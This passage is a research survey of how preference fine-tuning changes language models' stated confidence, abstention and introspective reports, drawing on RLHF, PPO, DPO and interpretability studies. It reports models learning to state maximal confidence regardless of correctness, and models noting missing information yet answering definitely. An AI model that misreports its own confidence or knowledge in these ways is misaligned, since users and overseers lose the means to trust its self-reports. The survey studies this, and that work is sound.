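Leng and colleagues looked for a cause in the reward models. They took answers from RewardBench, which pairs a preferred answer with a rejected one for each prompt, and added a line such as "Confidence: 9" or "Confidence: 2" at the end. When two copies of an answer differed only in this line, the models they tested consistently favoured the copy with the higher number, whether the answer was a preferred or a rejected one. When the rejected answer had a high number and the preferred answer a low one, the models chose the rejected answer much more often than they did without the numbers.

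The pattern is somewhat different for ordinary phrases that express confidence or doubt. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports how a reward model from the open project OpenAssistant scored these phrases and how often people relied on them.

| Type of statement | Reward score | How often people relied on it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 4.03 | 86% |
| With an expression of certainty | 0.82 | 89% |
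| With an expression of doubt | −1.86 | 10% |

Under the Bradley–Terry formula, these scores mean that a statement with an expression of certainty would beat one with an expression of doubt about 94% of the time, but would lose to a plain statement about 96% of the time. Training with this reward model would discourage "I'm not sure" most strongly, but it could also make "I'm confident" less common by favouring answers with no self-report. People relied on plain statements and statements with an expression of certainty about equally often, so the large gap between their scores doesn't simply reflect how much people trust them.

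Leng and colleagues then tested how training with such preferences affects a model. They started from an SFT version of Llama3-8B and trained it with PPO (proximal policy optimization), the usual algorithm in RLHF. In one run, the prompts did not ask for confidence. In another, a quarter of the single-turn prompts asked the model to state its confidence from 0 to 10, so the reward model scored those statements along with the answers. The table gives the AUROC (0.5 is chance) of the stated confidence when the models answered directly.

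| Test | SFT | PPO | PPO with stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 0.518 | 0.502 | 0.500 |
| Science exams | 0.607 | 0.651 | 0.505 |
| Common sense | 0.589 | 0.582 | 0.511 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.551 | 0.544 | 0.525 |
| Object counting | 0.521 | 0.499 | 0.500 |
| Professional knowledge | 0.518 | 0.494 | 0.498 |

Ordinary PPO changed little. Discrimination fell slightly on five of the six tests and rose on science exams. This model's calibration error fell on four of the six tests, although Leng and colleagues write that PPO made calibration worse. The error probably fell because accuracy rose faster than stated confidence. If a model is overconfident throughout, its average confidence equals its accuracy plus its calibration error. On common-sense questions, accuracy rose from 72% to 76%, while average confidence, calculated this way, rose only from about 93% to 94%.

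When the reward model scored the confidence statements too, discrimination fell almost to chance, so the stated confidence was of little use for finding errors. The same calculation puts the model's average stated confidence between 99% and 100% on all six tests. Apparently it had learned to say "10" about nearly everything.

The effect was weaker in other conditions. When Llama3-8B reasoned in writing first, AUROC fell from 0.650 to 0.545 on science exams but rose slightly on TruthfulQA. In a Mistral model that answered directly, the largest fall was from 0.588 to 0.544. The SFT versions' reports were not very informative even before preference training, with a best AUROC of 0.65 on these tests, so there was limited information to lose.

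Ordinary DPO had little effect on verbal confidence in the Mistral model. Between the SFT and DPO versions, AUROC changed by less than 0.02 on every test with direct answers, and calibration error changed by 0.04 or less. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that DPO badly damaged agreement among samples in a different Mistral lineage. The two models were trained on different data, so the comparison is loose, but it's another reason not to assume that when one measure of confidence changes, the others do too.

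Leng and colleagues propose two fixes for PPO, both of which reduced calibration error. One trains the reward model further on answers with random confidence figures, so that it favours high figures on preferred answers and low figures on rejected ones. The other removes the figure before scoring the answer, then rewards high confidence if the score is above a running average and low confidence if it is below. Neither method uses correct answers in training, so the model learns to express high confidence when the reward model scores its answer highly, even though that answer may be wrong.

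### The recoding test

Recoding a model's confidence reports can help distinguish a shift in scale from a loss of information. A researcher measures how often the model was right when it used a given figure or phrase, replaces the report with that success rate, and checks the recoded reports on new questions.

The test also needs a measure of discrimination, such as AUROC, because a model that makes the same report about every answer would also be well calibrated after recoding. Recoding that keeps reports in the same order doesn't change AUROC, so if AUROC is lower after fine-tuning, information was lost. If AUROC is as high as before and recoding restores calibration, fine-tuning changed the scale of the reports but kept the information in them.

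The recoding must also stay the same across different kinds of questions. If "very likely" means 90% on trivia and 40% on questions about misconceptions, a user would need to know the kind of question to interpret the phrase. Checking the recoding on only one test could miss this variation.

Kadavath and colleagues' temperature adjustment passes the calibration half of the test, and one temperature worked on several evaluations, which suggests that their RLHF mostly stretched the scale of the token probabilities. They did not compare discrimination before and after RLHF, but a temperature can make probabilities match success rates at many different levels only if the probabilities still carry information about which answers are correct.

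Tian and colleagues had chatbots express their confidence with phrases such as "almost certain" and "likely". They first assigned each phrase a probability from a survey of people, then replaced it with how often answers given with that phrase were correct on held-out questions. This cut the calibration error from 0.241 to 0.082 for GPT-4 on TruthfulQA, and from 0.376 to 0.047 for Llama-2-70B's chat version. It made no improvement for GPT-4 on trivia, where the survey values already worked well.

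These phrases clearly stood for different probabilities in the chatbots' output than in the survey. But part of the improvement could come from moving every phrase's probability towards the model's overall accuracy. Tian and colleagues' other measure, the accuracy that remains when the model skips its least confident answers, depends partly on that overall accuracy, so it can't show whether this happened. Without verbal reports from before RLHF, nobody can tell whether the training caused the mismatch.

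A single temperature helped much less when confidence was estimated from agreement among samples. On TruthfulQA, it reduced GPT-4's error only from 0.445 to 0.334. This may partly be an artefact of drawing ten samples. If all ten agree, the estimated confidence is exactly 100%, and no temperature can lower it.

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh, 2024) provides the broadest evidence that token probabilities still carry information about correctness after fine-tuning. The researchers tested 14 chat models on five multiple-choice datasets, with two phrasings of the prompt. For the ten most accurate models, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in 99 of 100 combinations. GPT-4 Turbo's average AUROC was 0.855, while Falcon 7B's was 0.518, barely above chance. More accurate models had better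 discrimination but not better calibration. Using only 20 labelled questions, the researchers set a threshold below which a model should decline to answer, which improved its score when wrong answers carried a penalty.

They conclude that fine-tuning distorts uncertainty information without erasing it. Their results support the claim that much of it remains, but they tested no base models, so fine-tuning may have erased some of it.

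The table shows how each study bears on the test. The studies grouped and counted answers differently, so their calibration errors are not directly comparable.

| Study | Measure of confidence | Preference stage isolated? | Result of the recoding test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kadavath and colleagues | Token probability | Partly: base models against RLHF models | One temperature largely restored calibration |
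| Tian and colleagues | Phrases | No | Recoding often restored calibration; no earlier discrimination to compare |
| Zhu and colleagues | Token probability | Yes, on one model with LoRA | RLHF left little new error to repair |
| Plaut and colleagues | Token probability | No | Discrimination remained in all but the weakest models |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | Agreement among samples | Yes, for one Mistral lineage | Calibration worsened; discrimination not compared |
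| *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* | Token probability and verbal confidence | No | Calibration worsened; discrimination not compared with base models |
| Leng and colleagues | Stated figures | Yes | Discrimination fell almost to chance in one model when the reward model scored its confidence |

Leng and colleagues' repairs also show that calibration can improve without better discrimination. On common-sense questions, the version of PPO that compares each score with a running average reduced Llama3-8B's calibration error from 0.173 to 0.046. Its AUROC was 0.584, almost the same as the 0.582 after ordinary PPO. The model had learned to state lower confidence figures, but they were no more useful for identifying its errors.

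Changing the temperature cannot recode a model's choice of words in the same way. *Relying on the Unreliable* reports that even at the highest temperatures, models expressed certainty more often than doubt. Raising the temperature makes unlikely words more common, but it does not make a model reserve "I'm not sure" for the answers that are likely to be wrong.

### What this means for premise 3

Premise 3 is that preference fine-tuning selects self-reports on a different condition from the one that shaped how humans use them. The reward models' preference for high stated confidence supports this premise, because they scored the more confident response higher even when they would otherwise have scored its answer below the alternative. Overconfident token probabilities and excessive agreement among samples are not evidence for the premise, since a reward for correct answers alone could produce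 both.

Leng and colleagues' two PPO runs link this preference to a change in the reports. Stated confidence stopped separating right answers from wrong ones when the reward model scored it, but changed little when the reward model did not. So premise 3 applies most clearly to reports that appear in the answers being compared. Percentages are probably rare in ordinary preference data, whereas phrases such as "I think" and "I'm not sure" are common. Studies that ask for a percentage may therefore underestimate how much preference fine-tuning has changed the phrases users see.

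But a biased reward model does not prove that raters like false confidence. Leng and colleagues note that the data used to train reward models generally lack stated confidence scores. The reward models must have learned to score "Confidence: 9" highly from something else, perhaps an assured tone that often accompanied good answers. If raters chose those answers because they were right, "I'm confident" could keep its old meaning and be false more often.

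Different preference data can also reverse the loss of information. Leng and colleagues gave the Mistral model further DPO training on pairs that rewarded high confidence in preferred answers and low confidence in rejected ones. On grade-school math problems where the model wrote out its working, the AUROC of its stated confidence rose from 0.525 to 0.718. Further DPO without the confidence pairs raised it only to 0.595. The condition in premise 3 therefore depends on the particular preference data and reward models used, and developers can change it.

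## "I don't know": ignorance, caution and refusal

"I don't know" is harder to test than "I'm confident" because it usually replaces an answer. It can also express ignorance, caution or refusal, and fine-tuning could make one of these uses more common without affecting the others.

### Four uses

| Use | Example | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Missing knowledge | A user asks which sport an obscure person plays | Ask for a guess many times. The guesses vary and are right no more often than chance |
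| Confidence below a threshold | The model has a date that is 60% likely to be right, but the user needs it for a contract | Say that a wrong guess costs nothing. The model answers, and does better than chance |
| Refusal on grounds of policy | A user asks which household products make a toxic gas | Ask for the same fact for a warning label. The model supplies it |
| Polite formula | "I don't know, maybe the second paragraph is a bit long?" | Ask for blunt feedback. The phrase disappears but the opinion stays the same |

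If a model still declines when wrong answers carry no penalty, it may lack the knowledge, or training may have taught it never to guess. Asking it to pick the answer from a list can help distinguish these two explanations.

Cochinescu (2026), in *Truth for Believable AI*, likewise holds that a model should decline to answer when it doesn't know and hedge when it is unsure. To check that hedges respond to evidence, the study includes a control that hedges everything. The control expresses as much doubt as possible, but its doubt cannot separate right answers from wrong ones. An "I don't know" said only out of politeness would have the same flaw.

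Sometimes the question lacks the information needed to answer it. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) give the example of an owner who asks how much prednisone to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but doesn't say what the dog weighs. "I don't know" is a correct reply, but it reflects the missing information more than it reflects the model. Many studies of abstention (declining to give a definite answer) use such questions.

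### The scoring rule behind the phrase

The threshold in the second use can come from a scoring rule. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose stating such a rule in every test question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, where t is the chosen threshold. If a model has a chance p of being right, its average score for answering is

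p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. At t = 0.75, the penalty is 3 points (the preprint misprints it as 2). An answer with an 80% chance of being right then scores 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, while one with a 70% chance loses 0.2. If t is zero, there is no penalty, so any guess with some chance of being right scores higher on average than "I don't know".

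What a listener can infer from the phrase therefore depends on the rule. Suppose a model can estimate exactly how likely it is to answer each question correctly, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1. If it follows each rule perfectly, the results are as follows.

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Threshold for answering | Questions it declines | Share of those it would get right if pressed |
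|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | None | – |
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 9 | 90% | 90% | 45% |

Under the strictest rule, the model could correctly answer almost half of the questions it says it doesn't know.

That isn't necessarily a change of meaning. People also want to be surer before claiming to know a drug dose than a football score. English leaves the standard for "know" partly to context, as it does for "quite tall". But although users can see the context of a conversation, they can't see a threshold that the model picked up in training.

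Most tests of language models have no penalty for guessing wrong. Of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave it partial credit, but its rubric may still rank it below a fair answer that contains invented facts. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) argue in a later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, that developers choose data, methods and models by such scores, so the scores shape the models. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than GPT-5-mini because it answered almost everything, although it got more than three-quarters wrong. This shows that the incentive to guess exists, but not how much of any model's guessing it explains.

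In preference fine-tuning, the reward model's scores take the place of the points. Answering pays when the chance of being right is greater than

(score for "I don't know" − score for a wrong answer) / (score for a right answer − score for a wrong answer)

Suppose a right answer scores 2, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −1. Guessing then scores better on average than "I don't know" only if the chance of being right is above one in three. But if the reward model misses half of all errors and gives those answers 2 as well, wrong answers average 0.5, so guessing always has the higher expected score. Training would then make "I don't know" rarer because raters missed mistakes, even if they didn't object to the phrase.

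Models can adjust how often they say "I don't know" when the prompt states the scoring rule. The 2026 paper tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 this way on SimpleQA, and all four abstained more as the penalty for wrong answers rose. But they still abstained too rarely. With penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question. With a penalty of 3, a negative score means that fewer than 75% of the answers a model gave were right.

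The researchers also tried a simple check: a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. Under ordinary scoring, the check cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, which would discourage a developer from adopting it. With a 1-point penalty for errors, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

In one training experiment, the reward for abstaining strongly affected how often a model said "I don't know". *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained Granite-3.3-2B, a small open model, on medical exam questions with different rewards for abstaining. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 increased the share of "I don't know" replies from 3% to 73%, while correct answers fell from 39% to 13% of the total.

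If all the remaining replies were wrong answers, the model was right in about 40% of its attempts at the lower reward (39 of 97) and 48% at the higher one (13 of 27). Declining the same number of questions at random would have left about 11% of all questions answered correctly, instead of 13%. So the model said "I don't know" far more often at the higher reward, but it was only slightly better than chance at choosing the questions it couldn't answer. This may be partly because, before reinforcement learning, the researchers had taught the model to abstain by replacing the right answer with "I don't know" on a random 30% of training questions, regardless of what the model knew. The same method did better on a set of mathematics problems, where it halved the number of wrong answers but reduced accuracy by 10%.

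### A default that familiar names switch off

These experiments measure when models abstain, but not what happens inside them when they do. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced this internal process in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They built a copy of parts of the model out of units called features, which are easier to interpret because they often correspond to recognisable concepts. They used the copy to form hypotheses about how features affect one another, then tested them by strengthening or weakening features in the original model.

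When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model produced an apology and a statement that it could find no definitive record of such a sports figure. Features associated with sport pushed it towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features outweighed them. Features that respond to the chat format activate this group, so it seems to be on by default when the model acts as an assistant. Features for unfamiliar names add to the effect.

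When the question was about Michael Jordan, the model answered "Basketball". Features associated with Jordan activated other features for known names and known answers, and these suppressed the "can't answer" group. When the researchers switched on the known-answer features for the Batkin question, the model named an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. When they suppressed those features for the Jordan question, the model sometimes gave uncertain replies such as "Hypothetical".

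The same mechanism can produce wrong answers. When asked to name a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that Karpathy did not write. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, it replied that it could not confidently name one. Karpathy's name had weakly activated the known-answer features, apparently because the model recognised the name even though it could not recall a paper. When the researchers suppressed those features enough, the model declined to answer.

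The default therefore responds to whether a name is familiar, which only roughly indicates whether the model knows the particular fact. As with the frog's signal, the circuit failed in the Karpathy case on Millikan's view but performed its function on a view like Neander's.

Some results didn't fit the account. Activating the unfamiliar-name features in the Jordan question was not enough to make the model decline, and the other interventions had to be strong to have much effect. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism. Their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their examples from those prompts.

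Policy refusals depend on different features from admissions of ignorance, though both can begin with the same words. The model declined to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, which together release a toxic gas. Features for harmful requests drove this refusal, rather than features for unfamiliar names. Anthropic had trained the model to begin refusals with "I apologize", and its reply about Batkin began the same way. A user who reads only the opening therefore cannot tell whether the model lacks the information or is refusing on policy.

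### Where the default comes from

Without the chat format, the same model completed a sentence about Batkin's sport with "Pickleball". Lindsey and colleagues attribute the difference to fine-tuning, which trains the model not to guess when it acts as an assistant. But this compares two prompts in one finished model, so it does not show how a base model differs from a tuned one, or whether the default came from SFT or preference fine-tuning.

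A model may learn to recognise names before it learns to say "I don't know" by default. *Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) found directions in a model's internal activity that track whether it recognises a person or a film. The paper found them with tools trained on the base model, yet the same directions could make the chat version refuse to answer or invent facts. This suggests that fine-tuning connected an existing signal to a new reply. Policy refusals may develop in a similar way. When Lindsey and colleagues trained their tools only on pretraining text, they found very few refusal features, so the model may first learn about separate kinds of harm and later learn to refuse harmful requests.

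If this is right, fine-tuning can make a self-report depend more on what it describes. In the text that a base model copies, "I don't know" reflects what the writers didn't know. After fine-tuning, the phrase depends partly on what the model itself recognises. That helps users, so training can change what controls a self-report without corrupting it.

Less is known about which training examples create the connection. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) tries to trace abstention to individual SFT examples, and notes that there has been little research on how abstention develops during realistic SFT.

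### Hedges, abstention and numbers in one model

A model's "I don't know" may share a source with its other expressions of doubt. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, tested this in Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with 450 short puzzles. In one, the model is told that a stamp is in a yellow, a white or a black case, but not the black one, and is asked whether it is in the yellow one. The evidence leaves this open, so a good reply expresses uncertainty. In a third of the puzzles, the evidence did settle the answer.

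The model replied in three formats. It could complete a sentence with a word such as "is" or "might", say "I don't know" when the answer could not be determined, or rate its confidence from 1 to 5. When the evidence left the answer open, it wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of cases with words, 27% with the "I don't know" option and 80% with ratings, where only a 5 counted as certain.

The researchers then identified 20 internal features that pushed the model towards words like "might", and strengthened them in the cases it had got wrong. In the sentence format, raising them to at least two and a half times their normal strength corrected about 94% of the errors. At three times normal strength, the features turned 30 of 82 wrong answers into "I don't know", but corrected only 1 of 241 wrong scores.

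So "might" and "I don't know" partly share an internal cause in this model, and that cause has little effect on its numeric confidence ratings. This matters for research on verbal confidence, which often asks for a number. Fine-tuning could damage a model's percentages and leave its "I don't know" mostly intact, or the reverse. The numeric prompt was somewhat ambiguous, though. It asked how confident the model was about the answer without first asking for an answer, so a model could choose 5 because it was sure that the evidence left the question open.

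Qwen3-4B also seems to have the opposite default from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its assertive replies came from a broad set of shared features, and it expressed doubt only when a few dedicated features overrode them. When Mazzaccara and colleagues suppressed the 20 uncertainty features in cases it had got right, it stopped expressing uncertainty. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the contrast may not come from training. Mazzaccara and colleagues did not test a base model.

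### Abstention before and after fine-tuning

The most direct comparison of training stages comes from Kirichenko and colleagues. Their benchmark combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, such as questions with false premises or missing details. It counts caveats and requests for clarification as abstention, and excludes most policy-based refusals. Another language model judged the replies, and its judgments matched human labels on 88% of a sample.

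One study tested Tülu 3, a series of open checkpoints that starts from the Llama 3.1 base model and adds SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on checkable answers. SFT and DPO mostly made the model abstain more often where it should, though not on questions that lacked necessary context. Reinforcement learning then reduced abstention. Preference fine-tuning therefore doesn't always suppress admissions of ignorance. The drop during reinforcement learning is what we would expect if the checker gives points only for correct answers.

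Two models given further training in reasoning abstained 24% less on average than their counterparts without it. Some models wrote in their reasoning that information was missing, then gave a definite answer. This is stronger evidence than a low abstention score alone that a model's report doesn't match its doubt, because the doubt appears in the model's own text.

Other studies show that the effect of a training stage depends on what developers put into it. In *When Silence Is Golden* (2026), SFT on questions about dates and periods turned overcautious models into overconfident ones, even though the training included abstention. Reinforcement learning then improved abstention on the easier questions but made it worse on the harder ones. By contrast, in *Abstain-R1* (2026), reinforcement learning that rewarded correct abstention achieved a better balance than SFT alone. A version with more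 SFT declined more unanswerable questions than any other version, but it also declined more answerable ones than any other trained version.

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, argue that tuned models often imitate abstention without being uncertain. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite logic problems whose correct answers were all either "True" or "False", then added "Unknown" as an option. Accuracy fell by about 20 points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. The extra option had little effect on ordinary multiple-choice exams.

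Replacing "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean" had almost the same effect. In one reply, the model explained that it was choosing the word as "a placeholder for uncertainty". The prompt alone was enough to make the model use a word in a sense it doesn't have in English.

When the researchers removed the extra option, the models correctly answered about 66% of the problems they had declined. Ling and colleagues take this as evidence that the models could have answered, but guessing between two options gives 50%. If a model can solve some of the problems and guesses the rest, 66% corresponds to solving only about a third. Declining such problems would be correct under any scoring rule with a 75% threshold for answering.

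"Unknown" in these logic datasets also has a technical meaning, that the premises neither prove nor disprove the conclusion. A model that chose it may have made a mistake about logic without reporting anything about itself. When the researchers asked the models why they had abstained, their answers cited the problem rather than their own ability in at least 94.6% of cases. That explanation was false, but a model that had made such a mistake would give the same one.

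The study also found that small tuned models in Google's Gemma 4 family chose "Unknown" more often than their base versions, but the gap largely closed in the larger models. In three versions of Olmo-3-7B, adding the option raised the internal probability of "Unknown" most after SFT, less in the base model, and least after reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. This suggests that SFT is the main source of the effect. Neither comparison isolates preference fine-tuning, so the Tülu 3 comparison is better evidence about that stage.

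### Disclaiming knowledge as a side effect

Fine-tuning can change how often a model says "I don't know" even when the training has almost nothing to do with knowledge. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, trained models on short reactions to everyday events such as a late bus. Another model had written each reaction as someone who held one of six beliefs about themselves, including that they were incapable and that they were capable. Each belief had about 343 reactions, and the events were the same for all six.

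The researchers then added "I don't know" as an option to multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. On questions that both versions answered correctly without the option, the "incapable" version gave "I don't know" 2.7 to 5.6 times as much probability as the "capable" version did. The result held in all five sets of trained models, which covered three models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer. A loss of knowledge doesn't explain the difference, because the two versions were about equally accurate without the option.

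Copying doesn't explain the effect either, since the phrase appeared in only 4 of the 343 "incapable" reactions. Reactions written from the belief of being worthless contained it 5 times but had a smaller effect. In one model, a Gemma, the other negative beliefs also raised abstention by more than half as much as the "incapable" belief did, so part of the effect there may come from a generally negative tone. The measure was the probability of a listed option, which may not match how often the models would write the phrase in conversation.

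The "incapable" models might have a higher threshold for answering and decline the questions they were least likely to get right, in which case the phrase would still carry information. They might instead disclaim knowledge of easy and hard questions alike. Wu and colleagues did not compare these patterns, so their results show that use of the phrase changed, but not how well it still indicates what a model knows.

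The training was SFT, and it did not select "I don't know" for any effect the phrase had. On the teleosemantic account, the phrase therefore gained no new function, although it became a less reliable sign of what the model could answer. Preference fine-tuning might have a similar side effect. If raters prefer a modest assistant, the model could learn to say it doesn't know things that it does know, even if the phrase appears in none of the answers they compare.

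## Whether a report draws on the state it names

Measuring how often a model says "I don't know", and how often that is true, does not show whether the phrase depends on what the model knows. The same applies to any self-report and the state it names.

### Access and content

A report has access to a state if it depends causally on that state and varies with it more than with other states. A fuel gauge stuck at half is right whenever the tank is half full, but it lacks access because the needle would point there at any fuel level. A gauge whose needle moves as much with engine heat as with fuel depends on the fuel, but it also lacks access because a driver couldn't tell which of the two had moved the needle.

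A self-report can be accurate without drawing on the state it names. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, points out that a model may correctly call itself a transformer only because training taught it to. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, call a self-report faithful if it is accurate and grounded if it causally depends on the state it describes, and they count it as introspection only if it is both. Lindsey also requires the dependence to be internal. A model that notices it keeps writing about bread and concludes that bread is on its mind doesn't meet this requirement, because it has only read its own output, as anyone else could.

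Most theories of content require something like access, at least in the past. Shea, Neander, and Coelho Mollo and Millière all include such a link in their conditions for content. Millikan requires less. On her theory, a kimu's inner state can be about snorf it has never seen, but even that state helped kimus only because red and safety went together where they lived. Similarly, if a model's use of "I'm confident" had never varied with the quality of its answers, raters could not have favoured the phrase for marking good answers, however carefully they judged.

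These theories require access to the named state only during selection, so a report that later loses access can keep its content and misrepresent the state. If convention fixes meaning, access isn't needed. Someone who says "My blood pressure is normal" without having measured it has said something meaningful, and perhaps true, but has no basis for saying it.

### Stated confidence

When a model states its confidence, it could work out the figure when asked or retrieve something it formed while answering. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) tested these possibilities mainly in Gemma 3 27B, a tuned open model from Google, using trivia questions. The prompt contained the model's own short answer, then a line break, then a request for its confidence. The model processes text from left to right, so what it computes at the line break cannot depend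 on the later request.

The researchers copied the model's internal activity at the line break from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one. The stated confidence fell, although the question and the answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised it. Swaps between two questions with equal confidence had no such effect, and neither did swaps made one token later.

In a version with a very short prompt, they also blocked the model's access to parts of the text as it stated its confidence. Blocking the question and answer changed the reply about 10% of the time, no more than blocking an irrelevant token did. Blocking the line break changed it about 21% of the time. With a longer prompt, blocking the line break made no difference, perhaps because the information had already spread to the tokens in between.

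This model's stated confidence therefore seems to draw on an evaluation that exists before anyone asks for it. The evaluation includes more than the probability of the answer's tokens. Six measures of those probabilities together explained 10.0% of the variation in stated confidence, while the activity at the line break explained 38.0%. Kumaran and colleagues describe the evaluation as a richer assessment of how well the answer fits the question. Stated confidence was still slightly worse than average token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.71 compared with 0.75.

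Zhao and colleagues searched two small tuned models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, for the components that make their stated confidence too high. When a model had given a wrong answer with high confidence, they replaced that answer in the conversation with the right one and asked the model for its confidence again. They kept the cases where this lowered the model's preference for high confidence figures and traced which components accounted for the difference.

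A small group of components, mainly in the middle and later layers, produced most of the preference for high figures, and largely the same group did so on different sets of questions. When the researchers removed the 3,000 most important connections, under 0.6% of the total, the preference fell by 74% to 79%.

These components respond to whether the answer shown is the one the model gave, and hardly at all to whether that answer is right. In one case, Qwen had given Henry Feilden's occupation as architect, when he was a politician. Replacing wrong answers like this with the truth lowered the preference for high figures by 8.5 points on the researchers' scale, and replacing them with another plausible error, such as "priest", lowered it by 7.7 points.

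The finding applies to the cases the researchers selected. In other cases, where the right answer raised the model's confidence as it should, they found a different circuit that shared none of its ten most important components with the first.

Both findings can hold if a model forms an evaluation of its answer and a later component raises the number it reports. Suppose the model evaluates three answers at 30, 50 and 70 on a scale that stops at 99. If the later component adds 20 points, the model reports 50, 70 and 90, and a user who knew about this shift in scale could correct for it. If it adds 70 points, the model reports 99 for all three, so its reports no longer distinguish between the answers even though its evaluations still do.

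Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, interprets the two studies as a sign that the information exists but the output doesn't convey it. In Cacioli's own test, Gemma 3 4B stated near-maximum confidence for 97.7% of its trivia answers, with an AUROC of 0.554. A simple classifier that read the model's internal activity reached 0.805. This resembles the 70-point push, but a classifier can also find information that a model never uses. Kumaran and colleagues could read confidence from several positions in the text where changing the activity had no effect on the report.

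Both groups repeated their main tests on Qwen2.5-7B, so the evaluation and the upward push probably both exist in at least one model. Nobody has yet traced how one affects the other.

Neither study compares checkpoints, so neither shows where the push comes from. Zhao and colleagues suspect that post-training strengthens it, and they name comparing base, SFT and RLHF versions as the next step. A stronger push would explain why Leng and colleagues' model stated "10" for nearly every answer after PPO. In that case, the training would have left the model's evaluation of its answers intact and damaged only its ability to report that evaluation. But the outputs are equally consistent with a model that had stopped evaluating its answers.

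### Concept injection

A researcher can compare stated confidence with the share of right answers, but no answer key exists for a report such as "I notice an odd thought". Lindsey's solution, called concept injection, is to put a known state into the model and see whether the report changes. The method adds a pattern of activity that stands for some concept, such as bread:

new activity = old activity + strength × (activity for "bread" − average activity for other words)

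Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject thoughts into them, and asked whether they noticed one. In one trial, the injected pattern came from text in capital letters. Claude Opus 4.1 replied that it noticed what seemed to be an injected thought, related to loudness or shouting. Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the injected concept about 20% of the time at the best layer and strength, and almost never reported an injected thought when none had been injected.

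Naming the injected concept is weak evidence that a model has access to its internal state. If a researcher stimulates the pattern that makes a model write "love" and asks what it is thinking about, the model may write "I am thinking about" as a stock opening and then "love" because of the stimulation. It is harder to explain in this way why a model would report an injection, since the pattern for "bread" has no direct connection with the idea of an injection. Opus 4.1 also reported the injection before it had written anything that could have revealed it. The rest of a reply may still be invented. Opus 4.1 called the shouting "overly intense", and the experiment had no way to check that description.

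In another of Lindsey's experiments, which is closer to ordinary use, the researcher inserted the word "bread" into Opus 4.1's response where it made no sense, as if the model had written it. When asked about the word, the model said it was an accident. But if the researcher had also injected the pattern for bread into the model's activity before that word, the model accepted the word as intended. This second report was false, because the researcher had written the word in both cases. It still depended on the model's earlier activity, so a report can draw on an internal state and be wrong about where a word came from.

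### What DPO changed

The best evidence that preference fine-tuning can make a self-report more informative comes from *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), which applied concept injection to open models at different stages of training. The prompt told the model that half of the trials would contain an injected thought, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. Another language model judged the replies. The main score is the share of injection trials in which the model reported a thought (the detection rate) minus the share of trials without an injection in which it did so (the false-alarm rate).

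Base models answered yes almost indiscriminately when asked about injected thoughts. The base version of Gemma 3 27B reported a thought in 42.3% of trials without an injection and no more often in trials with one, so its yes answers were right slightly less than half of the time. The tuned version detected about 38% of injections with no false alarms. Its yes answers were therefore all correct, but after a no there was still about a 38% chance that the researchers had injected something.

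Gemma's developer has not released the model's intermediate checkpoints, but OLMo-3.1-32B comes with a version from each training stage. The researchers tested these versions and also trained new ones on 5,000 of OLMo's public preference pairs.

| Version of OLMo-3.1-32B | Detections minus false alarms, in points |
|---|---|
| Official SFT version | −11.5 |
| Official DPO version | +9.8 |
| SFT version after the researchers' own DPO | +14.4 |
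| The same, with preferred and rejected answers swapped at random | +0.6 |
| The same, with every pair reversed | −21.8 |
| SFT version after more SFT on the preferred answers | −13.5 |
| Base version after DPO, without SFT | +8.4 |

The change appeared after DPO but not after SFT, even when SFT used the same preferred answers. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* attributes this mainly to the contrast between a preferred answer and a rejected one, because another loss with that contrast worked about as well. But training on reversed pairs, which contain the same contrast, made the model much worse, so something about the answers that people or models preferred must matter too.

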